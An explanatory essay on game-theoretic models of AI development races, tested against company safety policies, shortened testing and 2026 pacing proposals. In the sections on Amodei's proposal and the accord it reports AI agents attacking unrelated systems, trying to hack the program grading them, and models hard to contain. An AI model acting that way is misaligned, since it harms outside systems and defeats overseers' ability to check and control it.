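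If two teams have μ = 1 and an enmity of 1, and neither knows how capable either team is, both choose a safety level of 0.5. If one team lowered its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning would rise from 50 to 51 percent. Winning is worth 0.5 to it, because its AI would work half the time, so it would gain 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005. In the 50 percent of cases where it would have won anyway, it would be 1 percentage point more likely to cause a disaster, an expected loss of 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005. The gain and the loss cancel, so neither team has a reason to change its safety level, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent.

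With n teams, the same reasoning gives a safety level of μ / (e × n), or 1 if that is smaller. Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everybody's. With μ = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everybody knows everybody's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
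| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Halving the enmity between competing teams makes the race much safer. The race is always safest when teams don't know their own capabilities or their rivals', because a team that knows it is weak will take more risks, and a leader that sees a rival close behind will drop precautions to stay ahead.

The result about ignorance depends on this model's assumption that even the smallest lead guarantees a win. In *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Nicholas Emery, Andrew Park and Robert Trager added some luck to the outcome and found that knowing a rival's capability can then make the race safer. Rivals who discover they are close still cut corners on safety, but those who discover they are far apart compete less.

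Armstrong and colleagues set the value of success to 1, so their model can't show by itself that a bigger prize means more danger. The prize comes in only through enmity, which one can write as

e = (own success − rival's success) / (own success − disaster)

Suppose a team would earn $100 billion by winning, $20 billion if a rival won, and nothing after a disaster. Compared with winning, it would be $80 billion worse off if a rival won and $100 billion worse off after a disaster, so its enmity is 80/100, or 0.8. If both sums double, its enmity stays at 0.8 and it takes the same precautions. If only the winner's sum doubles, its enmity rises to 180/200, or 0.9, and the race becomes more dangerous. With the original sums, a team that dreaded disaster as much as losing $900 billion would have an enmity of only 80/1,000, or 0.08.

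### The price of a month's delay

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, explicitly includes a commercial prize in a model of AI developers during a "takeoff period". This period begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer decides how much of its computing power to use to make its AI more capable. Using more gets it to the end of the period sooner but leaves less time for safety research. A developer that arrives early has a better chance of winning the prize, and a catastrophe at any developer wipes out every developer.

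The model uses these symbols:

- N is the number of developers.
- r is the discount rate per month.
- Π is the contested prize, which goes to one developer.
- B is the secure stake, which every developer keeps whoever wins, as long as there is no catastrophe.
- π is the contested prize as a share of everything the developers stand to gain, or Π / (Π + NB).
- κ measures how much a head start helps. Each month of lead multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by e^κ, where e is now the usual mathematical constant, about 2.718.

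Gan measures danger as a hazard that adds up over time. Removing 1 percent of hazard raises the chance of avoiding a catastrophe by about 1 percent, for example from 50 to 50.5 percent. A racing developer will accept one more month of delay only if such a month, taken by every developer, would remove at least this much hazard:

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Gan's main example has three developers, a discount rate of 0.25 percent a month, κ = 0.075 and Π = 3B. The contested share π is then one half, and the threshold is

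3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5 = 8.25%

or about 8.3 percent a month.

Suppose three developers compete for a $300 billion prize, and each also has a secure stake of $100 billion. Each has a one-in-three chance of winning, so it expects $200 billion in total. If one developer alone waits a month, its chance of winning falls by about 1.7 percentage points, which costs it $5 billion, and getting its money later costs another $0.5 billion. Suppose also that a month's delay by all three would reduce the hazard by 6 percentage points. Each developer is responsible for a third of the danger, so waiting alone reduces the hazard by only 2 points, which is worth $4 billion to the developer that waits. Because this is less than the $5.5 billion it would lose, it doesn't wait.

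If a common rule made all three developers wait, none would fall behind the others. The delay would cost them $1.5 billion in total and save $36 billion. Under such a rule, they would accept any month of delay that removed at least 0.25 percent of hazard, a threshold set by the discount rate alone.

The most important result for the question of the prize comes from changing Π and B:

| Change | Contested share (π) | Hazard that a month must remove |
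|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 8.3% |
| Contested prize doubles | 67% | 10.8% |
| Secure stake doubles | 33% | 5.8% |
| Both double | 50% | 8.3% |

Doubling both the extra value of winning and what developers would keep if they lost does not change how careful they are, because a catastrophe would then destroy twice as much. Developers become less careful only when the extra value of winning grows relative to what they would keep anyway, and they become more careful when that secure amount grows. So AI could be worth quadrillions without making developers more reckless, if coming second were also worth quadrillions.

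In Tullock's model, doubling the prize doubles spending, because chips and salaries don't become more expensive as the prize grows. But when developers take less care, they risk losing the prize itself, so a bigger prize raises what they could lose as well as what they could gain. A larger AI market could therefore lead to far more data centers without changing how much danger developers accept.

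In Gan's model, racing developers have a 49 percent chance of catastrophe if the contested prize equals one secure stake, 75 percent if it is three times as large, and 81 percent if it is nine times as large. The last increase is small because the developers are already using all the computing power the model allows them for research.

### Where Gan's numbers come from

In Gan's main example, three racing developers get through the takeoff period in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule, they take 69 months, with a 6 percent chance. The 18 months and the 75 percent are inputs taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts about AI. The model calculates the 69 months and the 6 percent from those inputs and several others, so none of these numbers is a forecast.

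Gan assumed that racing developers put half of their computing power into research and chose κ to produce that result, so κ isn't a measurement either. The model therefore can't show that the contest makes developers go this fast, but it does show that the other incentives in it are too weak to explain such speed at such a high risk. If the prize went to a randomly chosen developer, so that speed brought no advantage, the takeoff period would last 55 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 12 percent.

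On those figures, the contest accounts for 63 of the 69 percentage points between racing and the common rule. But its share depends on which cause is removed first. If each developer already counted all the danger from its own research, instead of a third of it, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 33 percent with the contest still in place. Removing the contest would then lower it by only the remaining 27 points or so. Developers hurry as much as they do both because they want to win and because most of the danger falls on others.

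The contest for the prize is less to blame for the danger if AI is less likely to cause a catastrophe. With a 25 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, the threshold for accepting a month of delay is 1.7 percent, and the contest explains less than half of the gap on average. Below about 12 percent, the contest isn't needed to explain the assumed speed, because developers would put at least half of their computing power into research even if a lottery decided the prize. Waiting would reduce the risk too little to justify the delay. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5 to 10 percent, although those surveys don't ask about a takeoff at full speed.

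Under the common rule, developers spend only 0.06 percent of their computing power on research. Gan assumes that computing power keeps doubling every six months, so after 69 months a developer would have almost 3,000 times as much, and 0.06 percent of that would be more than its whole supply at the start. If chip production slowed down, the same rule would come much closer to stopping research.

Gan also leaves out what developers earn from customers during the takeoff period. Anthropic's customers have moved quickly to better models, so a developer that slowed down would probably lose sales immediately, as well as some chance at the later prize. The model counts only the developers' own losses from a catastrophe. A rule that included everyone else's losses would presumably be stricter, unless it gave a lot of weight to the benefits that slowing down would delay.

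### When danger makes rivals slow down

Rivals might become careful once the danger is great enough. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a study for the research organization RAND, gives the simplest account of when this could happen. It describes two countries, but the reasoning also works for companies. Each country chooses normal or accelerated development. The first to build AGI gets A and the other gets B. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the extra danger. A country that develops normally while the other accelerates has a chance x of being first.

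Accelerating against a cautious rival is worthwhile if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

Suppose two countries are racing, and coming first is worth 100 and coming second 40. Accelerating raises a country's chance of coming first from 50 to 80 percent if the other does not accelerate, and from 20 to 50 percent if it does. Either way, the gain is worth 0.3 × 60 = 18. If the added danger lowers the accelerating country's payoff by only 10, each country does better by accelerating. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because both then end up with 60 instead of the 70 each would have had if neither had accelerated.

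If the danger carries a penalty of 30, a country no longer gains by accelerating against a cautious rival. It still gains by accelerating against a hasty one, because the danger already exists and the country might as well try to win. The situation is stable when both countries are cautious and also when both race. A high penalty therefore makes restraint possible, but only if each country believes that the other will hold back.

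A − B is the contested part of the prize, as in Gan's model. If A and B rise by the same amount, nothing changes. But if both double, the gain from accelerating rises from 18 to 36, and a danger that would mean a loss of 30 no longer deters the countries. Gan gets a different result because a company in that model loses only its own stake if there is a catastrophe, and that stake also doubles. A government that cares about its citizens' lives would lose much more, but that loss doesn't grow with the AI market. So a larger total prize could tempt a cautious government to race without changing how cautious a purely selfish company is.

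*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change their speed at any time and react to each other. Safety research advances at its own steady pace, more slowly than a firm can develop AI. There is no danger until either firm gets ahead of safety research, after which both could lose all their future profits.

As an invented example, suppose a month of development at full speed raises a firm's profits by 8 percent and lowers its rival's by 6 percent. Safety research moves at half of full speed. If both firms race, their profits grow by 2 percent a month, and if both keep level with safety research, by 1 percent. Racing together therefore gains each of them 1 percent a month. A firm that slows to half speed while its rival races gives up 4 percent a month. If the two start level with each other and with safety research, the outcome depends on the risk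 of going beyond it:

| Monthly risk of disaster | What the firms do |
|---|---|
| Below 1% | Both race |
| 1% to 4% | Both race, or both keep level with safety research |
| Above 4% | Both can keep level, and racing regardless is no longer stable |

A high enough risk makes selfish firms slow down even without a government or a treaty, but the risk may have to be very high. A risk of 3 percent a month adds up to about 30 percent over a year, and at that level two firms that each expected the other to race would still race. Restraint also becomes harder to reach if the firms are already far ahead of safety research, because the leader would have to pause for a long time and might prefer to keep racing.

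Doubling all the profits in this example would not move the cutoffs, because they depend on percentage gains. That agrees with Gan's result. A larger market makes firms more reckless only if it also increases the value of a lead relative to what they already earn.

*Racing to Ruin*, the other paper by Fudenberg and Koh, assumes that a firm that stops can't start again and that only new development is dangerous. If each firm sees at once when the other stops, the race has a definite limit. For example, if the next step would raise a firm's profits by 4 percent if its rival stood still, but carries more than a 4 percent risk of disaster, the firm can stop, knowing that its rival will too. A monopolist might stop earlier, since it has no rival to take customers from, but it would never go further than the two competitors.

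Other models give less reason for optimism. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, supposes that the risk of disaster depends only on the most reckless developer. If a developer's rivals are already as reckless as possible, being careful lowers its chance of winning without making anyone safer. So when all developers are completely reckless, none has a reason to become careful, however terrible the disaster would be. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) similarly describes rivals who race as if the risk didn't exist.

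Developers might race to build AGI even when its expected value is negative. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that each firm keeps racing in this situation once there are enough firms. As an invented example, suppose a catastrophe would cost a firm $100 billion and the prize is worth $50 billion. If the firm stays out, the others have a 30 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, so it expects to lose $30 billion. If it joins, the risk rises to 40 percent, but it wins the prize half the time when nothing goes wrong. It then expects to lose $40 billion from a catastrophe and gain $15 billion from the prize, a net loss of $25 billion. Joining is the better choice, although the firm would be better off if nobody raced.

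Dziuda gave the same explanation in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she teaches. It may explain why some executives warn about AI and build it anyway. They could sincerely believe AI is dangerous and still think that staying out would barely reduce the danger.

The hopeful and gloomy models differ mainly in what one developer can achieve by slowing down. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger stops growing when the leader pauses, at least until its rival catches up, and the rival can respond by pausing too. In Polborn's model, a careful developer achieves nothing if its rival is reckless. Three or four developers are nearly level in 2026, so the gloomy assumption seems closer to the truth for any one of them acting alone.

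### More rivals and hidden progress

Gan finds that more developers make the race more dangerous:

| Developers | Hazard that a month must remove | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 28 months | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 15 months | 81% |

As more developers join the race, each has more rivals to take the prize from and is responsible for a smaller part of the danger, so each has more reason to favor speed over safety. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, dividing a fixed supply of researchers and chips among more firms also leads the firms to use more of it for speed and less for safety.

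Polborn finds that when the prize is small compared with the cost of a disaster, the second developer creates the danger, but a third or fourth reduces it, because a little extra recklessness is less likely to decide who wins in a crowded field. If the prize is worth a tenth of the cost of a disaster, Polborn's formula for the temptation to take more risk gives a value about a third lower with five developers than with two. But if the prize is worth more than the cost of a disaster, a third developer increases that temptation under the same formula.

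Much of the disagreement comes from how the models assign danger to developers. Gan's main version divides a fixed amount of danger among them, so each developer's share shrinks as others join. In another version, each new developer adds its own danger, which seems more realistic for companies that each train their own AI models. In that version, the temptation created by the contest peaks at three developers and then declines, as it does in Polborn's formula when the prize is three times the loss. The overall danger still rises in Gan's calculations because more developers are doing dangerous research.

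Hidden progress can also undermine restraint. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* includes a version in which firms can't see each other's new models until their release. With the same invented profits as before and a discount rate of 2.5 percent a month, firms can sustain restraint while hiding models for up to 21 months if the risk of going beyond safety research is 2 percent a month. If the risk is 1.2 percent, they can sustain it only if they hide models for no more than about 4 months. With a longer delay, a firm that cheats gains a large enough lead to make the resulting race worthwhile.

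This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that ignorance was safest. But the teams in their model choose a safety level once and never react to one another, so they can't make restraint depend on what a rival does. Developers release new AI systems every few months and follow each other closely, so the later model fits them better.

More openness doesn't always help, though. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that suspect their rival might never stop. If trust is low, both race until disaster. If trust is moderate, faster detection can at first make things worse, because each firm would rather wait for proof that the other has stopped. Detection helps them both stop only once it is fast enough.

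### Remedies inside the models

Gan's model gives a rough way to compare several remedies. These are the chances of catastrophe with three developers and the same inputs as before:

| Remedy | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| None | 75% |
| One developer almost stops its research | 57% |
| Every developer spends 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5% | 54% |
| The developers share half of the contested prize equally | 49% |
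| A common speed limit that delays them by at most 12 months | 47% |
| A common speed limit with no deadline | 6% |
| Every developer publishes all its findings at once | 6% |

Sharing the prize addresses the incentive to race more directly than other remedies do. Under a *windfall clause*, developers promise in advance to give away part of any extremely large profits. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) studies this idea using Armstrong and colleagues' model. In these models, the outcome depends heavily on who gets the money.

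In the worked case with two teams, suppose the winner would earn $100 billion and the loser nothing. If the winner has to give the loser $20 billion, enmity falls from 1 to 60/80, or 0.75, and the chance of disaster falls from 50 to 33 percent. Giving the $20 billion to a charity that neither team cares about would make the prize smaller but leave enmity at 1 and the chance of disaster at 50 percent.

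In Gan's model, a gift to outsiders helps because the developers also have a secure stake that the clause does not affect. If half of the contested prize goes to outsiders, the threshold for accepting a month of delay falls from 8.3 to 5.8 percent. If the developers share that half among themselves, it falls to 4.5 percent. A clause that pays only for good causes may be fairer, but one that also pays the losers does more to slow the race. Either kind works only if developers believe the winner will keep its promise once it is one of the richest companies in history.

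A common speed limit is the most effective remedy in the table, but a mild limit leaves a lot of danger. The limit also needs enforcement, because a developer that cheated would gain as much from a head start as it does now. Gan's calculation leaves out foreign developers, who might not follow the rule. Agreements between competitors about research can also raise antitrust problems.

Repeated dealings could help rivals keep such an agreement. In a version of the RAND model with many rounds, countries also benefit from ordinary AI before anyone builds AGI. If careful development yields more in the meantime, they may stick to it despite the temptation to accelerate for the final prize. In the earlier example, accelerating brings a gain of 18 and a loss of 10, for a net gain of 8. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, careful development needs to yield only about 0.9 more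 per round to outweigh that net gain. If the chance is 50 percent, it needs to yield 8 more. An agreement is therefore easier to make while AGI seems far away. Abraham and colleagues add that each side needs a way to check what the other is doing.

In Gan's model, requiring more safety work helps less than it should because developers respond by speeding up their research. When Gan raises safety's share of computing power from 5 to 25 percent, racing developers raise research's share from 50 to 75 percent, which leaves none for serving customers. This is reason to doubt how much safety audits alone can achieve, including those in the White House accord of September 2026. But the model's developers lose nothing by abandoning their customers, while a real company would lose its revenue and so would probably speed up less.

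The models differ most on what one careful developer can accomplish. In Gan's model of three developers, when one almost stops its research, the other two reduce the share of computing power they use for research only from 50 to 35 percent. This achieves about a quarter of what the same limit would achieve if it applied to all three. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more optimistic. According to UChicago Harris, a firm in their model that can convincingly commit to more safety work leads its competitors to slow down, which can leave all the firms better off.

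Even in Gan's model, how rivals respond to a small slowdown depends on the prize. With three developers, the rivals also slow down if the contested prize is more than three times the secure stake, and speed up if it is less. Gan's example is exactly at that threshold, so they do neither. One company's restraint could therefore help a little or backfire a little, and nobody knows the real size of the prize or the stake.

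In Gan's model, publishing every finding immediately would work as well as a common speed limit. No developer could get ahead by hurrying, and each would have to consider the whole danger of its research, because its discoveries would speed up every other developer. Today's open-weight releases are far from this. Developers usually publish a model some time after building it, which preserves their head start, and they keep much of their research private.

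Gan also assumes that the prize would survive publication and go to one of the developers at random. If every company had the same AI model, competition would probably pass much of the prize on to customers. That would remove the reason to race, but it could also remove the profits that pay for the research. Gan's model omits foreign rivals and people who would use the published findings to do harm. For dangerous capabilities, these omissions could matter more than the race.

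## Whether developers behave as the argument predicts

The contest models predict that developers will take less care when rivals are close. One experiment has put volunteers in a simplified race. The companies' safety policies and release decisions are more direct evidence but harder to interpret, because several motives could lead to the same decision.

### A race for two pounds

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of participants play the role of companies racing to develop a technology. They recruited 471 people through the survey website Prolific, and 340 finished. Each received £2 for about 20 minutes, plus a bonus of up to £5.

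In every round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. Each also earned points:

| | Rival plays safe | Rival plays unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Player plays safe** | 1 | 0.6 |
| **Player plays unsafe** | 2.4 | 2 |

From the fifth round on, the game had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players got 50 each. A winner or tied player then risked a "setback" that wiped out everything they had earned in the game. The chance of a setback was proportional to the share of rounds in which that player had chosen unsafe development, and reached 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group, if they had chosen it in every round.

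Suppose the game lasts nine rounds. If both players always play safe, each gets 59 points. If one of them plays unsafe once, that player wins outright with 110.4 points. Even in the 90 percent group, one unsafe round in nine brings only a 10 percent risk of a setback, so that player can expect about 99 points. But if both play unsafe in every round, each has 68 points before accounting for the risk of a setback, and in the 90 percent group each can expect to keep only about 7. In the 10 percent group, each can expect to keep 61, slightly more than if both had played safe.

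After the first round, the volunteers played unsafe an average of 64 percent of the time in the 10 percent group and 56 percent in both the 60 and 90 percent groups. Before collecting data, the researchers had predicted that players would be more careful at 90 percent than at 60, but they weren't. The researchers had also expected the players' taste for risk, measured by a choice between gambles, to affect how they played, but found no such effect.

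They then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that players copied each other. A player's odds of playing unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so. Someone who would otherwise play unsafe half the time would then do so about 70 percent of the time.

The finding in the paper's title has weaker support. Each step further behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third, but only when both players had just played safe, and the estimate was barely statistically significant in just one version of the analysis. After a player's own unsafe move, the estimated effect was reversed, and players who were ahead were more likely to play unsafe again.

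The rules also gave trailing players a good reason to gamble. Only a winner or a tied player could suffer a setback, so a player who was already losing risked almost nothing by playing unsafe. In real AI development, a company that lost the race would still be exposed to a catastrophe.

Still, the experiment shows that people will match a rival's risky choices even when they have no investors to please and only £2 to win. It can't show how strongly a company would react, since companies have lawyers, boards and months to think. The game also had no shared hazard, since a player's setback harmed nobody else.

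The experiment also can't show whether a bigger prize makes people more reckless, because the prize was always 100 points. A better test would raise only the winner's prize for some pairs, and both the winner's prize and the loser's payment for others. If the models of Armstrong and of Gan are right, raising only the prize should make players less careful, while raising both should make little difference if a setback could also wipe out the loser's payment.

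### Safety policies with an exit

The leading developers publish policies stating which safeguards they will have in place before they build or release dangerous models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all accounted in writing for the possibility that their competitors will be less careful.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lets the company reduce its safeguards against a particular danger if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without similar protection. OpenAI has to confirm that this has happened, judge that the reduction would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the reduction publicly. It also promises to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

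Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has loosened. The first version, from September 2023, committed the company to pause training if its safeguards were not ready, with an exception only for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe. The October 2024 version added that Anthropic might lower its requirements if any competitor passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. In February 2026, the company dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that such commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

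The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* recommends some of its measures to the whole industry. Google may decide whether to adopt them based partly on whether other developers do.

A reasonable argument for these clauses is that restricting OpenAI's model prevents less harm if a terrorist can already get help from a competitor's unprotected model. The argument is much weaker for the risk that a developer loses control of its own AI, because a second uncontrollable system adds a second danger whatever the first company did.

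These clauses are some of the best evidence that competition affects safety, because the companies wrote them about themselves. The clauses don't show that money is the reason, since a charity that expected a reckless competitor to go ahead anyway might write the same clauses.

### Tests cut short

OpenAI spent about six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023, when no competitor had anything as good. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that the company had squeezed the main safety tests of its successor, GPT-4o, into a single week. Staff had sent invitations to the launch party before they knew the results. According to the Wall Street Journal, executives wanted to launch GPT-4o before Google's annual developer conference, and it came out the day before. OpenAI said it had not cut corners, though it admitted the launch had been stressful for its staff.

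The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that some testers had less than a week to evaluate OpenAI's o3 model. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work faster. That may well be true, but one GPT-4 tester said that some of that model's dangerous abilities were found only after two months. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025, about three weeks before it published a safety report on the model.

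The decline from six months to a few days fits the prediction that developers take less care as rivals get closer. But developers also began releasing models more often over the same period, and a small update needs less testing than a new system. People can also ignore warnings even without a competitor. NASA had no commercial rival when it launched the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 despite engineers' objections.

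A more serious case came out in September 2026. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) relays a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is right, the executives knew about the concerns and went ahead, but that alone does not show that they did so because of competitors.

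### Releases held back

Developers have also delayed or restricted their models. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic opened Claude to customers the following March. Google also had a chatbot before ChatGPT came out, and both companies stopped holding theirs back once OpenAI had released one.

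In July 2025 OpenAI postponed releasing an open-weight model to run more safety tests, because it could not withdraw the model once people had downloaded it. The delay lasted less than a month.

Anthropic's restriction of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 was more significant. The model was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, so Anthropic offered it only to selected organizations that could use it to repair their own systems. Fortune (2026) reports that these included big technology companies and banks, and that Anthropic added 150 more in early June. A week later the company released a model of the same class to everyone, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

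Anthropic must have lost some sales by doing this, but not enough to hurt it much. Its revenue grew by 144 percent in that quarter. A developer loses few sales through restraint when no competitor can offer an equivalent product, so the case is weak evidence of what Anthropic would have done if OpenAI had been a week from releasing one.

A company can also restrict a model's release without slowing development, because it can still use the model for its own research. If AI is good at speeding up that research, keeping the model private may even lengthen the company's lead.

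### Amodei's proposal

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. First, AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded their work. Amodei worries that within six to twelve months such a swarm could take over much of the internet's computing power and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

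He proposes three steps:

1. Each developer gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast AI advances.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, whatever others did, but it did not commit to slowing down alone. This is how a developer in Gan's model would behave. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

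Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, responded favorably. Fudenberg and Koh add that more than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed for pacing.

Competitors who agree to improve their products more slowly may be breaking antitrust law. Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. On September 18, less than a week after the essay appeared, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI company. The Associated Press reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) that the subscribers regard the executives' public support for slowing down as an illegal agreement. Several executives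 praising the same idea is weak evidence of an agreement, but the suit gives company lawyers a good reason to keep executives from talking to their competitors.

Critics doubt Amodei's motives. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) accepts that commercial incentives are dangerous but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. A company in the lead would benefit from a rule that keeps everyone in their current position.

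That interest is real, but it doesn't make the proposal a bad one. In the models, even completely selfish developers would be better off with a common limit if the danger is high enough. So a developer's support for such a limit doesn't show whether it cares about safety, even if it is in the lead.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) proposes legislation that would include speed limits on AI that improves itself, testing, and audits. He also writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue, or a substantial part of its lead, for its mission. Amodei has an interest in making this claim, but outsiders could see at least one example, the Mythos restriction.

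### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed an agreement called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, together with executives from OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic, Nvidia and xAI. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives most of its text. Each company promises four layers of protection:

- controls that monitor its models' abilities and behavior during training and use, including whether they hack other systems
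- an internal team that checks that the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their safety standards, and accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later. The accord has no penalties and, as Gan points out, doesn't limit how fast the companies can develop AI.

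It is therefore the kind of agreement one would expect from companies that want to keep competing, since every signatory can meet its terms without falling behind. The audits could still prevent accidents, because a board committee would receive reports from someone other than the executives in charge of the launch. This could particularly help in cases like OpenAI's, where staff had reportedly seen a problem coming. Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start".

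Two months later, on November 24, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. In internal tests, the companies had found these models hard to contain or control. Some employees thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back.

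If the companies hold these models back and lose significant sales as a result, that will be the strongest evidence so far against the simple version of the argument, in which a big enough prize overcomes any caution. But the employees were also discussing whether to keep future models for internal use only, and Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

### Whether safety pays

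Some executives argue that caution and profit go together. The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026) quotes Mark Zuckerberg as saying that the accord should give Americans and "our customers confidence" that the technology works as intended. A bank that lets an AI agent move money will pay more for one that follows instructions.

Amodei describes a similar pressure from employees. When someone joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few recruits have done this, he writes, those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top". This pressure could be strong in an industry where a few researchers can command $100 million in pay, though the evidence for it is his own experience.

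Lawsuits have also changed products. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who had killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI. The company introduced parental controls the following month. Later that year, after several families had sued it, Character.AI stopped letting children have open-ended conversations with its chatbots.

As with Russell's household robot, these pressures work best when the person harmed is a customer or can go to court. They are much weaker when the harm is a catastrophe. In September 2026, as Basu notes, OpenAI was reportedly trying to raise money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. If the company were worth that much, and one of its decisions carried a 1 percent chance of a disaster costing the world $100 trillion, the expected harm would be $1 trillion. The owners can't lose more than their company is worth, so their financial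 incentive to avoid the disaster would reflect an expected loss of only $14 billion, or 1.4 percent of the expected harm.

Customers can't easily judge this kind of risk either. They can see whether a model writes good code, but not whether it would behave differently if it were much more capable. Passengers care a lot about airline safety, but governments still test aircraft before anyone can fly in them. In June 2026, Amodei called for AI rules modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration.

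### Other reasons to hurry

A developer might race even if it cared nothing for profit. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. That May, Altman wrote to Musk, in an email later disclosed in court, that if AI was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. There was no $30 trillion market then. The founders believed in a mission and expected someone else to build AI anyway, and that was enough to start the competition. OpenAI later turned to investors because it couldn't pay for enough computing power as a charity.

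Rivalry between countries is another possible motive. In its 2025 AI Action Plan, the American government said the country was "in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence" (Wilson Center, *America's AI Action Plan After One Year*, 2026). Amodei argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. But this motive doesn't explain why American companies compete so hard with each other. OpenAI, for example, had nothing to gain against China by launching GPT-4o a day before Google's conference.

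Chief executives may also keep racing for fear of being replaced. Russell says that investors would remove any who stopped. The closest thing to a test came in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, investors pressed for his return, and he was back within five days. Most of the board members lost their seats. The dispute wasn't simply about speed, but directors at other companies will have noticed that Altman won.

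Zuckerberg is a good counterexample, because he has spent as aggressively as anyone even though he controls a majority of Meta's votes and shareholders can't remove him. In September 2026, Altman announced that OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". The company was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time, which suggests it expected investors to tolerate some caution, at least when that caution didn't stop it from building new models.

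### Telling the motives apart

The motives are hard to separate because making money helps with most of the others. A developer that wants to set an example needs to sell enough to stay at the frontier. Amodei writes that the Race to the Top works better for the leading company, and admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. A company will make most everyday decisions the same way whether it wants to lead for the good of humanity or for the money.

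They should behave differently when circumstances change:

| If the developer mainly wants to | It should slow down when |
|---|---|
| win a larger share of the profits | coming first no longer pays much more than coming second |
| keep its country ahead | foreign developers fall far behind or accept the same limits |
| make sure a careful company leads | another company it trusts is ahead |
| avoid a pointless sacrifice | its rivals demonstrably slow down too |
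| satisfy its investors | they support a slower plan or can't remove its managers |

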